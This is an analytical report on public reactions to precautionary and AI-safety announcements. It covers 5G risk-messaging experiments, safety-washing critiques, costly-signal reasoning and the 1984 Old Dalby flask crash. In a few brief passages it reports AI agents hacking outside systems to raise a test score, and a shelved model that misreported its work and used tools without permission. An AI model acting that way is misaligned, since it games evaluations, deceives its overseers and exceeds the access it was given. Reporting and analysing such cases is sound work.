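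All participants had read about a debate over the risks, so they all already had the risks in mind. The groups differed in whether they learned that somebody had acted or wanted action, which suggests that what people inferred from this explains the result better than a reminder of the risks does. Half the participants in each group also read that some scientists doubted whether the current protection was sufficient, and this made no significant difference. People may pay more attention to what organisations do than to experts' doubts, though Wiedemann and Schütz suggest that the sentence about those doubts may have been too weak to have an effect.

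In their smaller experiment, with 84 people, trust fell among those who read about giving residents a say in where masts went. *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* (Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 639 people at two Swiss universities, one in the German-speaking and one in the French-speaking part of the country. But a later review lists it among the studies that found no effect on trust. The Swiss study deserves more weight because it had more than seven times as many people as the Innsbruck experiment.

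The effect on fear also shrank as researchers repeated the test elsewhere. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) pooled experiments from nine countries. The experiments varied the type of precaution, how the text presented it, and whether people rated phones or masts first. The results differed between countries and gave only partial support to the idea that precautions raise perceived risk. The effects were weaker and less often significant than expected. But the experiments gave no support to the hope that hearing about precautions calms people down.

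### Who becomes more worried, and how much it matters

In *The Effects of Precautionary Messages about Electromagnetic Fields from Mobile Phones*, Boehmert, Wiedemann and colleagues (2017) gave 298 university students either a basic text or one with precautionary information. The effect of the precautions on how threatening students rated the fields depended on how anxious they generally were, and this pattern differed between men and women. Students who read about precautions felt no more anxious at that moment than those who read the basic text, so people can apparently rate something as more threatening without feeling more distressed.

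*The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (Böhmert, 2018), a doctoral thesis, presents this experiment alongside two others and a meta-analysis of earlier studies. The meta-analysis found that precautionary recommendations raise the perceived risk of phones and masts. In the experiments, the rise appeared mainly among people who are not generally anxious, perhaps because anxious people already saw the risk as high.

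Böhmert also tried to improve the recommendations. One version explained that they were meant to offer something practical to people who were already concerned, and this had no effect on perceived risk. Another version explained why the precautions work, which Böhmert had hoped would reassure people. Instead, it made them think phones clearly more dangerous for someone who takes no precautions. That is hardly surprising, because explaining why holding a phone further away reduces exposure also explains why holding it close increases exposure.

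One of the experiments tested whether the extra worry could cause a nocebo effect, in which people develop symptoms because they expect something to harm them. Böhmert's participants believed that a Wi-Fi antenna was exposing them to radiation when it was not. Those who had read the precautionary advice reported no more symptoms than the others. Böhmert concludes that the rise in perceived risk is real but too small to have further effects.

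A later version of the meta-analysis, which Boehmert and two colleagues published in 2020, is slightly less alarming. It found no significant effect on the perceived risk of electromagnetic fields in general, but small increases for phones and masts. Fewer studies had measured trust, and their results were inconsistent.

### The 5G studies

The most recent experiments are much larger, and their participants are closer to a cross-section of the public. Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2025), in *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, recruited 727 people in Germany and 721 in Greece. Everyone read basic information about 5G and health from a fictional radiation protection agency, and about half also read six ways to reduce their exposure, such as keeping calls short.

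The advice did not raise worry or lower trust, both of which the researchers had expected. The only measure that rose was how much danger Germans saw for someone who takes no precautions, from 3.21 to 3.56 on a seven-point scale. The Greeks did not change significantly on any measure, although they were more worried than the Germans to begin with. The advice also had no greater effect on people who rarely thought about the subject, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

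The experiment with 2,169 people that Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues published in January 2026 is separate from the one discussed above, although the same team ran both in the same two countries in March and April 2024, with similar texts. Each had its own participants and its own preregistration, a plan made public in advance, and the later one excluded anyone who had taken part in the team's earlier studies on the subject. A fault in the team's texts or questions could still affect both.

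The later experiment added a third group, who read the advice together with an explanation of the difference between precaution and prevention. Prevention deals with a known risk, while precaution deals with one that may not exist. The researchers hoped that people who understood this would no longer think it contradictory to recommend precautions against something with no proven harm. These were the average scores, from 1 to 7:

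| | Basic text | Simple advice | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about the fields | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger if one takes no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger if one takes precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Trust in the authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |
| Confidence in reducing one's own exposure | 4.54 | 5.08 | 5.09 |

Simple advice did not significantly raise worry, and it made people more confident that they could protect themselves. People who read the advice with the explanation scored significantly higher on all three measures of risk than those who read the basic text. Trust did not change significantly in any group.

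The advice raised worry by 0.13 points, and the explanation raised it by another 0.17. The combined increase was significant, but neither step was significant alone. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that simple advice is harmless or that adding an explanation makes people more worried, though the explanation clearly failed to calm them.

Readers did not seem to find the advice contradictory either, since they rated the texts with advice as more consistent than the basic text. The researchers suggest that some may have taken the length of the text as a sign of how serious the matter was. Or they may have thought about it for longer. The group with the explanation spent about nine minutes on the survey, compared with six and a half for the group with the basic text.

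The researchers suggest that the newer studies may have found so little because they told people what they could do themselves, which may give them a sense of control. Many of the older studies described precautions that institutions take, such as stricter limits. No experiment has compared the two kinds directly, and the studies also differ in their participants and dates. But if this explanation is right, it is bad news for AI companies, whose safety announcements are nearly all about what the company will do. Someone who hears that a company has delayed a model because of its dangers can't do much about those dangers.

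A small average effect may also hide larger individual reactions. idw, a German science news service, describes a field experiment by a researcher named Frey, who mailed some participants an expert report on 5G, or a one-page summary of it, between two surveys. The average perception of risk did not change, but some people became more worried and others less. Part of that is probably people answering differently on different days. Still, if a message calms some people and alarms others, a company can face more angry opponents than before while its average rating stays the same.

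### From radiation authorities to AI companies

The phone experiments support a modest version of the view. Telling people about a precaution sometimes makes them see more danger, usually only a little more, and seldom calms them. The evidence that it lowers trust is much weaker. Gioino makes the stronger claim that talk of safety turns the public against the company that talks about it. The experiments offer little support for this beyond the result from 84 people in Innsbruck.

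It is hard to say whether an AI company would do better or worse than a radiation authority, because that depends on why people think companies issue warnings. Suppose the same listener, starting at 5%, thinks a company would be very reluctant to criticise its own product, and would do so with probability 0.3 if the product were dangerous and 0.02 if it were not. A warning is then 15 times as likely if the product is dangerous, and should raise her estimate to about 44%. Now suppose she thinks the company issues warnings to make the product sound powerful, and would do so with probability 0.9 if it were dangerous and 0.8 if it were not. A warning should then raise her estimate only to about 6%. So a listener who believes that warnings are marketing should be less frightened by them than one who thinks they are sincere, though she may have a low opinion of the company.

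The dangers also differ. A text that makes people more afraid of phone radiation within the legal limits probably moves them away from the truth, but nobody can assume the same about AI. If people underestimate what advanced AI could do, a warning that alarms them may bring their fears closer to the facts, even if the company considers it a failure of communication.

People in the 5G studies also answered questions only a few minutes after reading a short text on a screen, whereas Anthropic has warned about AI for years, and its customers and critics have argued about the warnings for almost as long. Someone who has heard many warnings from a company learns little from another one unless it contains something new. But a television campaign repeats its images many times, and nobody knows how long a small effect lasts or whether it accumulates.

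Experiments on other messages about AI would only partly substitute for experiments on safety announcements. News that an AI system has become more capable can worry people even when no company has tried to reassure them. Readers may trust an article less when a label says that AI wrote it, because they expect mistakes. Experiments on these messages don't test what happens when a company says that its product could be dangerous and that it is handling the danger responsibly. A warning label on a chatbot's answers is a little closer, but it concerns the reliability of one answer, while a company making a safety announcement asks people to rely on its judgement about much larger risks.

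The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could randomly assign members of the public to watch Anthropic's advertisement, an ordinary advertisement for the same product, or something unrelated to AI. They would then ask how dangerous people think AI is and how far they trust Anthropic, its competitors and AI companies in general, and repeat the questions a few weeks later. They would need to analyze the answers to each question separately, because viewers could become more afraid of AI and yet trust Anthropic more, perhaps at its competitors' expense. Viewers could also turn away from AI altogether, much as the airlines feared that frightened customers would take the train. The researchers would need roughly 400 people in each group to detect an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, about the size of those in the 5G studies.

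That would show whether the advertisement backfired, but not whether people were right to react as they did. To find that out, researchers could show people real safety announcements from several companies, with the names removed, and compare how much people trust each announcement with an independent assessment of how carefully the company behaves. If announcements from careful and careless companies earned the same trust, they would not be helping people judge which companies are careful.

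## The view that safety announcements serve the company

Some critics of the AI industry think careful and careless companies issue much the same safety announcements, because both gain from them. A warning can make a product sound powerful, draw attention away from problems the company would rather not discuss, or help it get the regulation it wants. These critics would not be surprised if people trusted announcements from both kinds of company equally. If they are right about why companies issue them, people have good reason to be suspicious of the announcements, whether or not AI is dangerous.

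### What a company can gain from a warning

AI companies need huge sums from investors, who must believe the technology will be powerful enough to repay them. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause human extinction. Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, was responding to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio thinks a warning can be true and still work as an advertisement, even if nobody means it as one.

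Serazio also studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and help for entrepreneurs, which are ordinary ways to sell software. If fear of extinction sold chatbots, companies would probably use it more in advertisements to customers, but Anthropic's burning house was unusual enough that Altman thought it was satire. The argument is more plausible if the audience is investors.

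Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction pushes aside dangers that already exist, such as military systems that use AI to kill people. The AP's report, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), also mentions subjects that the companies may find less comfortable, including mass surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres, and hacking by the companies' own AI agents.

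Shoker's argument is partly about what companies and governments work on, but it can also be a claim that warnings about catastrophe distract the public from immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, which made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. So warnings don't seem to distract the public, though they could still affect what politicians spend their time on.

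Companies may also want to influence how governments regulate them. Experts and former government evaluators told the AP that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be trying to set the terms for their own safety protocols. Strict rules can help large companies, which can afford lawyers and testers that small rivals can't. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) points out that a pause in AI development would also be convenient for Anthropic, since it would keep earning billions of dollars in revenue. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's safety narrative as a way to strengthen its market position. According to the analysis, Anthropic's limits on military use, for example, helped it gain a reputation for responsibility. This is in tension with Shoker's complaint, because it means that at least one company has publicised its position on military AI.

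David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, dismisses calls to slow AI down as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China. Sacks and Shoker both distrust the warnings, but Shoker thinks people should pay more attention to the harm AI does now, while Sacks thinks they should be less afraid and that the industry should not slow down. Serazio doesn't deny that the risks may be real. Someone who hears only that the warnings are marketing therefore can't tell whether to worry more or less about AI.

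Irish experts also doubted the evidence for Anthropic's claim that advanced AI could escape human control, according to *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as ‘clever marketing trick’* (Brennan, June 2026). This is a better objection than the one about marketing, because a company's motive for giving a warning doesn't determine whether the warning is true.

### GPT-2

Many people who doubt the companies' warnings mention GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue almost any piece of text, including a made-up news report about unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI released a small version but held back the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). It feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't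 sure the decision was right. News outlets ran headlines saying that the model might be too dangerous to release.

Many AI researchers were annoyed that OpenAI had shown GPT-2 to journalists before most researchers could examine it. They were used to publishing their models so that others could check them. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear while making the results harder to reproduce. Others thought it was sensible to consider misuse before releasing a model.

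OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, and no surge of fake news followed.

It is hard to say how much this counts against OpenAI. Even an honest and careful company will sometimes be wrong when it warns about a possible danger. OpenAI was also arguably early rather than mistaken, since later models made it cheap to produce fake text in bulk. The commercial motive was weaker than it would be now, because OpenAI was still a nonprofit with little to sell. But it set up a for-profit arm the following month and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July, so the publicity may have been useful.

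The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* cites the GPT-2 episode to criticize Anthropic, whose staff had just written that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. The blogger found it hard to take this seriously from "the folks who were worried back in 2019 about GPT-2". Anthropic didn't exist in 2019, but Amodei and several of its other founders were working at OpenAI then. The blogger conceded that they might be right this time.

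A false alarm is a good reason to give someone's next warning less weight, but how much less depends on the evidence for the new warning. OpenAI based its warning about GPT-2 on what it imagined people might do with the model. By autumn 2026, the AP had reported that leading companies' AI agents had hacked into outside websites. Anyone can check whether that happened without relying on Amodei's record as a forecaster.

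### What the companies write about

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) looked for signs of the companies' interests in documents published by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched the companies' websites for words such as "harm", "trust" and "safety", and collected 25 documents from each company, including blog posts about new policies, guidance for users and opinion pieces. All the documents dated from July 2025 or earlier. They then used critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading that examines how language gives some people more authority than others.

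De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, governments and users, but rarely made clear who would answer for harm. The companies asked for regulation but wanted it to be light. Anthropic wrote that rules should be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing the law on liability. The companies also described safety in the documents as a process that never ends, because nobody can predict everything an AI system will do. The researchers think this makes failures easier to excuse.

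These observations are useful, but they don't show that the companies are insincere. A company that didn't know how to make AI safe would also write that safety was unfinished and that it needed help from others. To tell sincere companies from insincere ones, researchers would need to find a difference between documents from companies known to be careful and those from companies known to be careless. De and colleagues describe their work as interpretive and formative. They also didn't ask readers what they thought of the documents, so the study provides little evidence about trust.

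Anthropic's position is now clearer, in at least one respect, than the vague one they describe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed an AI law.

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website. In 2024 "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. Wilfley and colleagues connect this to ethics-washing, in which a company uses ethics to improve its reputation but doesn't let ethics constrain what it does. The counts show which words OpenAI prefers, but a company can discuss bias or privacy without using the word "ethics", and the totals aren't adjusted for how much OpenAI published each year. A better test of Shoker's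 complaint would compare how often OpenAI wrote about war, surveillance or jobs with how often it wrote about extinction.

### Safety-washing

Safety-washing doesn't require anyone to lie. A company can give people the wrong idea by reporting a real improvement on a test that measures something other than safety.

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues, many of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, investigated how often this could happen. They combined the results of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a general capability score for each model, then checked how closely scores on various safety benchmarks followed it. Many followed it closely, including those on a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Others did not, and on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models tended to score as more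 dangerous.

If scores on a benchmark mostly rise with general capability, a company can improve its score by building a bigger model. The higher score then says very little about whether the company did any safety work, because a careless company's score would have risen too. The improvement may still be worth having, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users. Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to concentrate on problems that greater capability alone doesn't solve.

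### The case that the warnings are sincere

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to control. The simplest reply is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, years before he helped to found Anthropic. A stock market listing in 2026 can't explain why that work began. People with no AI company to promote have given similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

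This is good evidence that the fear is real, and Sacks's account has trouble explaining it. It is weaker evidence about why a large company publishes a particular warning when it does. Even if Amodei has worried about AI since 2016, his colleagues in marketing or government relations may decide which worries to publicize.

Another reply is that warnings invite regulation, which companies usually try to avoid. Anthropic told the AP that it had been asking for regulation for several years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The company could also have asked for much less if it only wanted to look responsible. Amodei's November essay calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. ABC News' *Anthropic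 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the essay also proposes blocking the training or use of models above certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match.

But a company risks little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass, and it may be wise to ask for one when some law is coming anyway. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Amodei published his proposals shortly before the Democrats, who had called for AI legislation, were due to take control of Congress. A better test will come if Congress writes a bill that would hold back Anthropic's own models and the company must decide whether to keep supporting it.

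Amodei's views on slowing down have also changed. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from such weak models, whereas current ones are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". That reasoning is coherent, but a critic could answer that Anthropic was also much smaller in 2023 and had more to lose by pausing, and both explanations could be true.

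Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", depends on sincere safety work also serving a company's interests. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the new recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. If this works, even a company that cares nothing about safety will copy Anthropic to hire people. That would benefit the public if the copied practices reduce the danger, but it would also make it harder to tell which companies would still be careful if safety stopped helping them recruit.

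### When restraint is a costly signal

People can learn about a company's motives by looking for things an insincere company would not do. The economist Michael Spence set out this idea of a costly signal in 1973, using degrees as an example. An employer can learn something about an applicant from her degree, even if the course taught her nothing useful, as long as less able people would find a degree too difficult to be worth getting.

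The same reasoning applies to a company that holds back a product. Let C be what this costs the company in lost sales and lost ground to rivals, and let R be what it gains in reputation. A sincere company also cares about reducing the danger for its own sake, and S is how much that is worth to it. For an insincere company, S is zero. So

a sincere company holds back if R + S > C

an insincere company holds back if R > C

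A delay therefore distinguishes the companies only if C is more than R but less than R + S. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a delay costs $3 billion (C) and brings a reputational benefit worth $1 billion (R), and that a sincere company values the extra safety at $4 billion (S). The sincere company gains $2 billion by delaying and the insincere one would lose $2 billion, so only the sincere one delays. But if delays impress the public and investors so much that R rises to $5 billion, both companies gain from delaying, and people can no longer tell from a delay which company is sincere.

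Real companies are harder to sort. Even one that cares nothing for the public will try to avoid accidents that would drive away its customers. Restraint is therefore better evidence of concern for the public when the danger falls mainly on people who don't buy the product. It is weaker evidence when the company had little choice. Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

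### OpenAI's pause and its shelved model

OpenAI paused training its models in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Almost any company would have had to stop and find out what went wrong, so the pause is only weak evidence that OpenAI is unusually careful.

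*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than its predecessor had been about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

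OpenAI gave up a more capable model that was nearly ready to sell, but it probably lost less than that suggests. Gangwar notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so its customers already had new models to use. OpenAI also expected its next models to be even more capable, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

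A company that was insincere about safety might also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because businesses don't want to pay for an assistant that misreports its work and uses their software without permission, and they might sue over the results. But Zeff says major AI developers rarely abandon a release because of safety concerns. Other companies have probably released models with similar faults, given how many AI agents misbehaved that summer. If so, shelving this one is some evidence in OpenAI's favour.

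### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He said the company needed time to protect the model's weights (the files someone would need to steal to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable.

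No accident forced the delay, so it could be a better signal than OpenAI's pause if it required a large sacrifice. Amodei thinks it did, and describes six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an outside estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's model of AI progress suggests that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic hasn't stopped its other research, and its staff can keep working with the models they already have.

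The estimate doesn't show how much business Anthropic lost through the delay, since a product that arrives six weeks late can lose customers even if the company's research has barely slowed. It also doesn't measure progress on what Amodei said the delay was for. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could reduce the danger without postponing any capability. But the estimate is a useful warning against judging a delay by its length. According to Lifland, the 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it as AI research speeds up. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their figure comes from the same forecasting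 model, so it is not independent confirmation.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Anthropic would have started pretraining in November anyway. Under a post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter asked whether the delay might be safety-washing. The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Then C would be close to zero and the delay would reveal nothing. Another commenter replied that someone inside would expose such a blatant deception. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic has let into the company might also be able to check. A third commenter pointed out that the delay was only one of several costly steps, and that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities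 to alignment and safety work, which would be expensive to fake for long.

The delay came 11 days after Anthropic had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record. The timing fits more than one motive. A company that expected a delay to impress investors would have wanted to announce it before selling the shares, while one that expected it to worry them would have preferred to wait. The shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. If investors were rewarding the delay, it would be a weaker signal of sincerity, because an insincere company would also want a higher share price. However, the AP doesn't say why the shares rose, and one day's trading in a newly listed company is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

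### OpenAI's proposal to limit capabilities

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The Next Web reported that the limits would change over time and that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing one. The two men suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game.

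So far OpenAI has given up very little for the proposal. If the companies agreed to it, each would lose less than if it held back alone, because its rivals would have to slow down too. This makes an agreement more practical than asking one company to stop, but it also means that an insincere company might be willing to sign. OpenAI would give better evidence of its sincerity if it set a limit low enough to hold back its own next model, and kept to it before its rivals had agreed to do the same.

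## What a staged safety test can prove

When a company announces a delay or proposes a limit, the public has to take its word for what is happening inside the company. A public test at least gives people something to watch. But passing the test shows little if an unsafe product would have passed too, and spectators often can't tell whether it would have.

### The train crash at Old Dalby

Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board sent spent reactor fuel to Sellafield by rail, in thick steel containers called flasks. By 1984 it had made more than 7,000 such journeys without an accident that released radioactivity. International rules required a flask to withstand several tests, including a nine-metre drop onto an unyielding surface and half an hour in an 800°C fire. The Board mostly used scale models and calculations to show that its flasks complied, and critics asked how anyone knew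 a full-size flask would behave like a model. According to *SAFEAS*, a 1993 article in the trade magazine *Commercial Motor*, Friends of the Earth claimed the industry would never test a flask in public.

The Central Electricity Generating Board decided to crash a train into a nuclear fuel flask. In *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), a set of documents for its guests, the Board explained that MPs, trade unionists and councillors were worried that its case about the flasks' safety record "was not being understood".

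On 17 July 1984, about 2,000 people sat in grandstands beside a test track near Old Dalby in Leicestershire. The flask weighed 48 tonnes and held steel bars in place of fuel, with water at 100 pounds per square inch, far above the pressure in normal service. It lay across the track on a derailed wagon so that the train would hit the joint between its lid and its body. An unmanned 140-tonne locomotive pulling three coaches then hit it at about 100 mph. The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train* (1984) describes sunshine, music and marquees, and a delay of about nine minutes while police removed protesters with a banner. The crash cost £1.6 million.

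The collision wrecked the locomotive. The flask had a gouge in its lid and had lost about 0.3 psi of pressure. Tso, Vince and Young (2007) point out in *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* that the gauge could barely detect such a small change. If the loss was real, about half a litre of water had escaped.

Walter Marshall, the Board's chairman, told the cameras that the public wouldn't take the experts' word and wanted to see it done. *Crash!* (Collins and Pinch, 2002) quotes him as concluding that if people still had doubts, "they're not going to be convinced by anything." He also said in a television interview that people shouldn't worry at all about the transport of spent fuel (quoted in IFLScience, *On July 17, 1984, Millions of People Tuned In*).

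### Why a nine-metre drop was harder

The Board's engineers had first calculated that a high-speed passenger train hitting a flask at 125 mph would produce about half the peak force of the routine nine-metre drop. For the demonstration they chose a heavier locomotive, which they expected to produce the same peak force at only 90 mph. These calculations were in the documents that the Board gave its guests, but the television pictures didn't convey them.

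The force in the crash peaked at 29 meganewtons, according to Blythe, Hart and colleagues in *The Central Electricity Generating Board Flask Test Project*. When the engineers dropped a full-size flask four months earlier, the force peaked at 75 meganewtons. By this measure, the crash was less than 40% as severe as the drop.

The train had more than fifty times as much energy as a flask that falls nine metres, which lands at only about 30 mph, but most of the train's energy went into crushing the locomotive and pushing the wreckage along the track. The main impact lasted up to a fifth of a second, and by the end the flask and the train were moving together. In the drop test, the flask hit a massive block of steel and concrete that hardly moved, so the flask's steel had to absorb nearly all the energy in about 15 thousandths of a second.

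The coaches made the crash more impressive but did not increase the peak force on the flask, according to the Board's calculations. However many coaches the locomotive pulled, they would start pushing it only after the locomotive and the flask had reached the same speed.

The engineers did try to make the collision severe. Blythe and colleagues describe how they lined up the flask so that one of its valves was in the way and the locomotive's wheels and tow hook would do the most damage to the lid bolts. The Board was also open with its guests about the calculations. But someone who saw only the news would reasonably have assumed that the train crash was a harder test than the drop. The Board had also carried out the drop test in public, at Cheddar in March, and anyone who wanted to know how strong the flask was would have learned more from it.

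### Greenpeace's objections and the engineers' reply

In LBC/IRN's *Nuclear cargo train crash tests fixed* (1984), a radio interview, a Greenpeace spokesman argued that the Board had rigged the tests. According to the sociologists of science Collins and Pinch, Greenpeace said that the flask was a stronger type than others then in use and that the locomotive had a comparatively soft front. Greenpeace also said that the Board had removed the wagon's wheels, which let the wagon slide instead of digging into the ground.

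The Board's own documents support much of this, though not the accusation of fraud. The flask's body was forged from a single piece of steel, a design the Board was introducing to replace its original flasks. The engineers explained that they chose an unused flask because they had to drill holes in it for instruments, and the best workshops for this weren't licensed to handle radioactive material. That is a good reason not to use a flask that had carried fuel, but people living beside the railway still didn't learn how one of the older flasks would have fared. Britain's newer gas-cooled reactors used another type. Its steel walls were 90 millimetres thick, compared with about 280 for the kind in the crash, according to Greenpeace UK's *Risks and Hazards Arising in the Transportation of Irradiated Fuel* (2006).

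The complaint about the soft locomotive is weaker. The Board's calculations confirmed that the force on the flask depended mainly on how the front of the locomotive collapsed, but the front would collapse in a real accident too. The crash was a fair test of whether a flask could survive being hit by a train, but it was too easy a test to support Marshall's claim that people had nothing at all to worry about.

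The engineers' main reply was that the crash was only the last part of a four-year programme that cost £4 million. In more than a hundred tests, they dropped flasks at an eighth, a quarter, half and full size, and ran models into rock, concrete and brick. They also surveyed the fuel's routes. Tso and colleagues report that these routes crossed 937 bridges, and that of the 77 the engineers visited, 55 were more than nine metres high and one was 50 metres high. Real ground gives way more than the drop test's surface does, so a fall from 50 metres would be less severe than the height suggests. The engineers estimated that a crash as severe as the staged one would happen about once in 75,000 years, and that a flask would fall more than 20 metres onto rock about once in 100 million years.

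This is a much better argument for the flasks than the crash was, but a television viewer couldn't check any of it. She would have had to accept the estimates of an organisation that the public, according to Marshall, had refused to believe.

The crash also did not test what a long fire would do to a flask. In December 1984, five months later, a train carrying petrol caught fire in the Summit Tunnel in the north of England and burned for several days. It carried no nuclear fuel, but the 2006 review, which Greenpeace commissioned, used the fire to model what might happen to three flasks trapped in a tunnel. The review describes this as a somewhat extreme case, and Greenpeace was not a neutral client. Still, a flask that would leak in a long fire could easily have survived the crash, so the crash is almost no evidence of how flasks would fare in such a fire.

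### Experiments and displays

In his 1988 article *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity*, Harry Collins used the crash to explain how experiments differ from displays. In an experiment, nobody is sure of the outcome beforehand, and experts may disagree afterwards about whether the experimenter did it properly. In a display, the performer has already mastered the effect and shows it to an audience. The physicist Michael Faraday, for example, struggled with his experiments in the basement of the Royal Institution in London and performed them in the lecture theatre upstairs once they worked.

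The Board's brochure for guests called the crash "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise" and a demonstration of its "total confidence" in the flasks. The engineers had already crashed quarter-scale models. Some lost the head of a bolt, but none leaked. The engineers had also written a timetable of what would happen in each fraction of a second after the impact.

But a demonstration can inform the public even if the engineers learn nothing from it. Viewers who doubted that engineers could use small models to predict how a real flask would behave saw them do so correctly. The Board also took a risk, since it couldn't have hidden a burst flask from live television. The mistake was to present the crash as settling the whole dispute, when the engineers had designed it to show one thing they already believed.

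Experts often can't settle such disputes by examining the test more closely. In *The Golem at Large*, Collins and Pinch describe a problem they call the experimenter's regress. People can't be sure a test was a proper one until they know what result it should have given, but they ran the test to find that out. Someone who already thinks the flasks are unsafe will take a pass as a sign that the test was too easy. Collins and Pinch also think technical disputes look simpler from a distance. Engineers and campaigners could argue about wheels and valves, while viewers at home saw a smashed locomotive beside an intact flask.

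### Whether the crash changed anyone's mind

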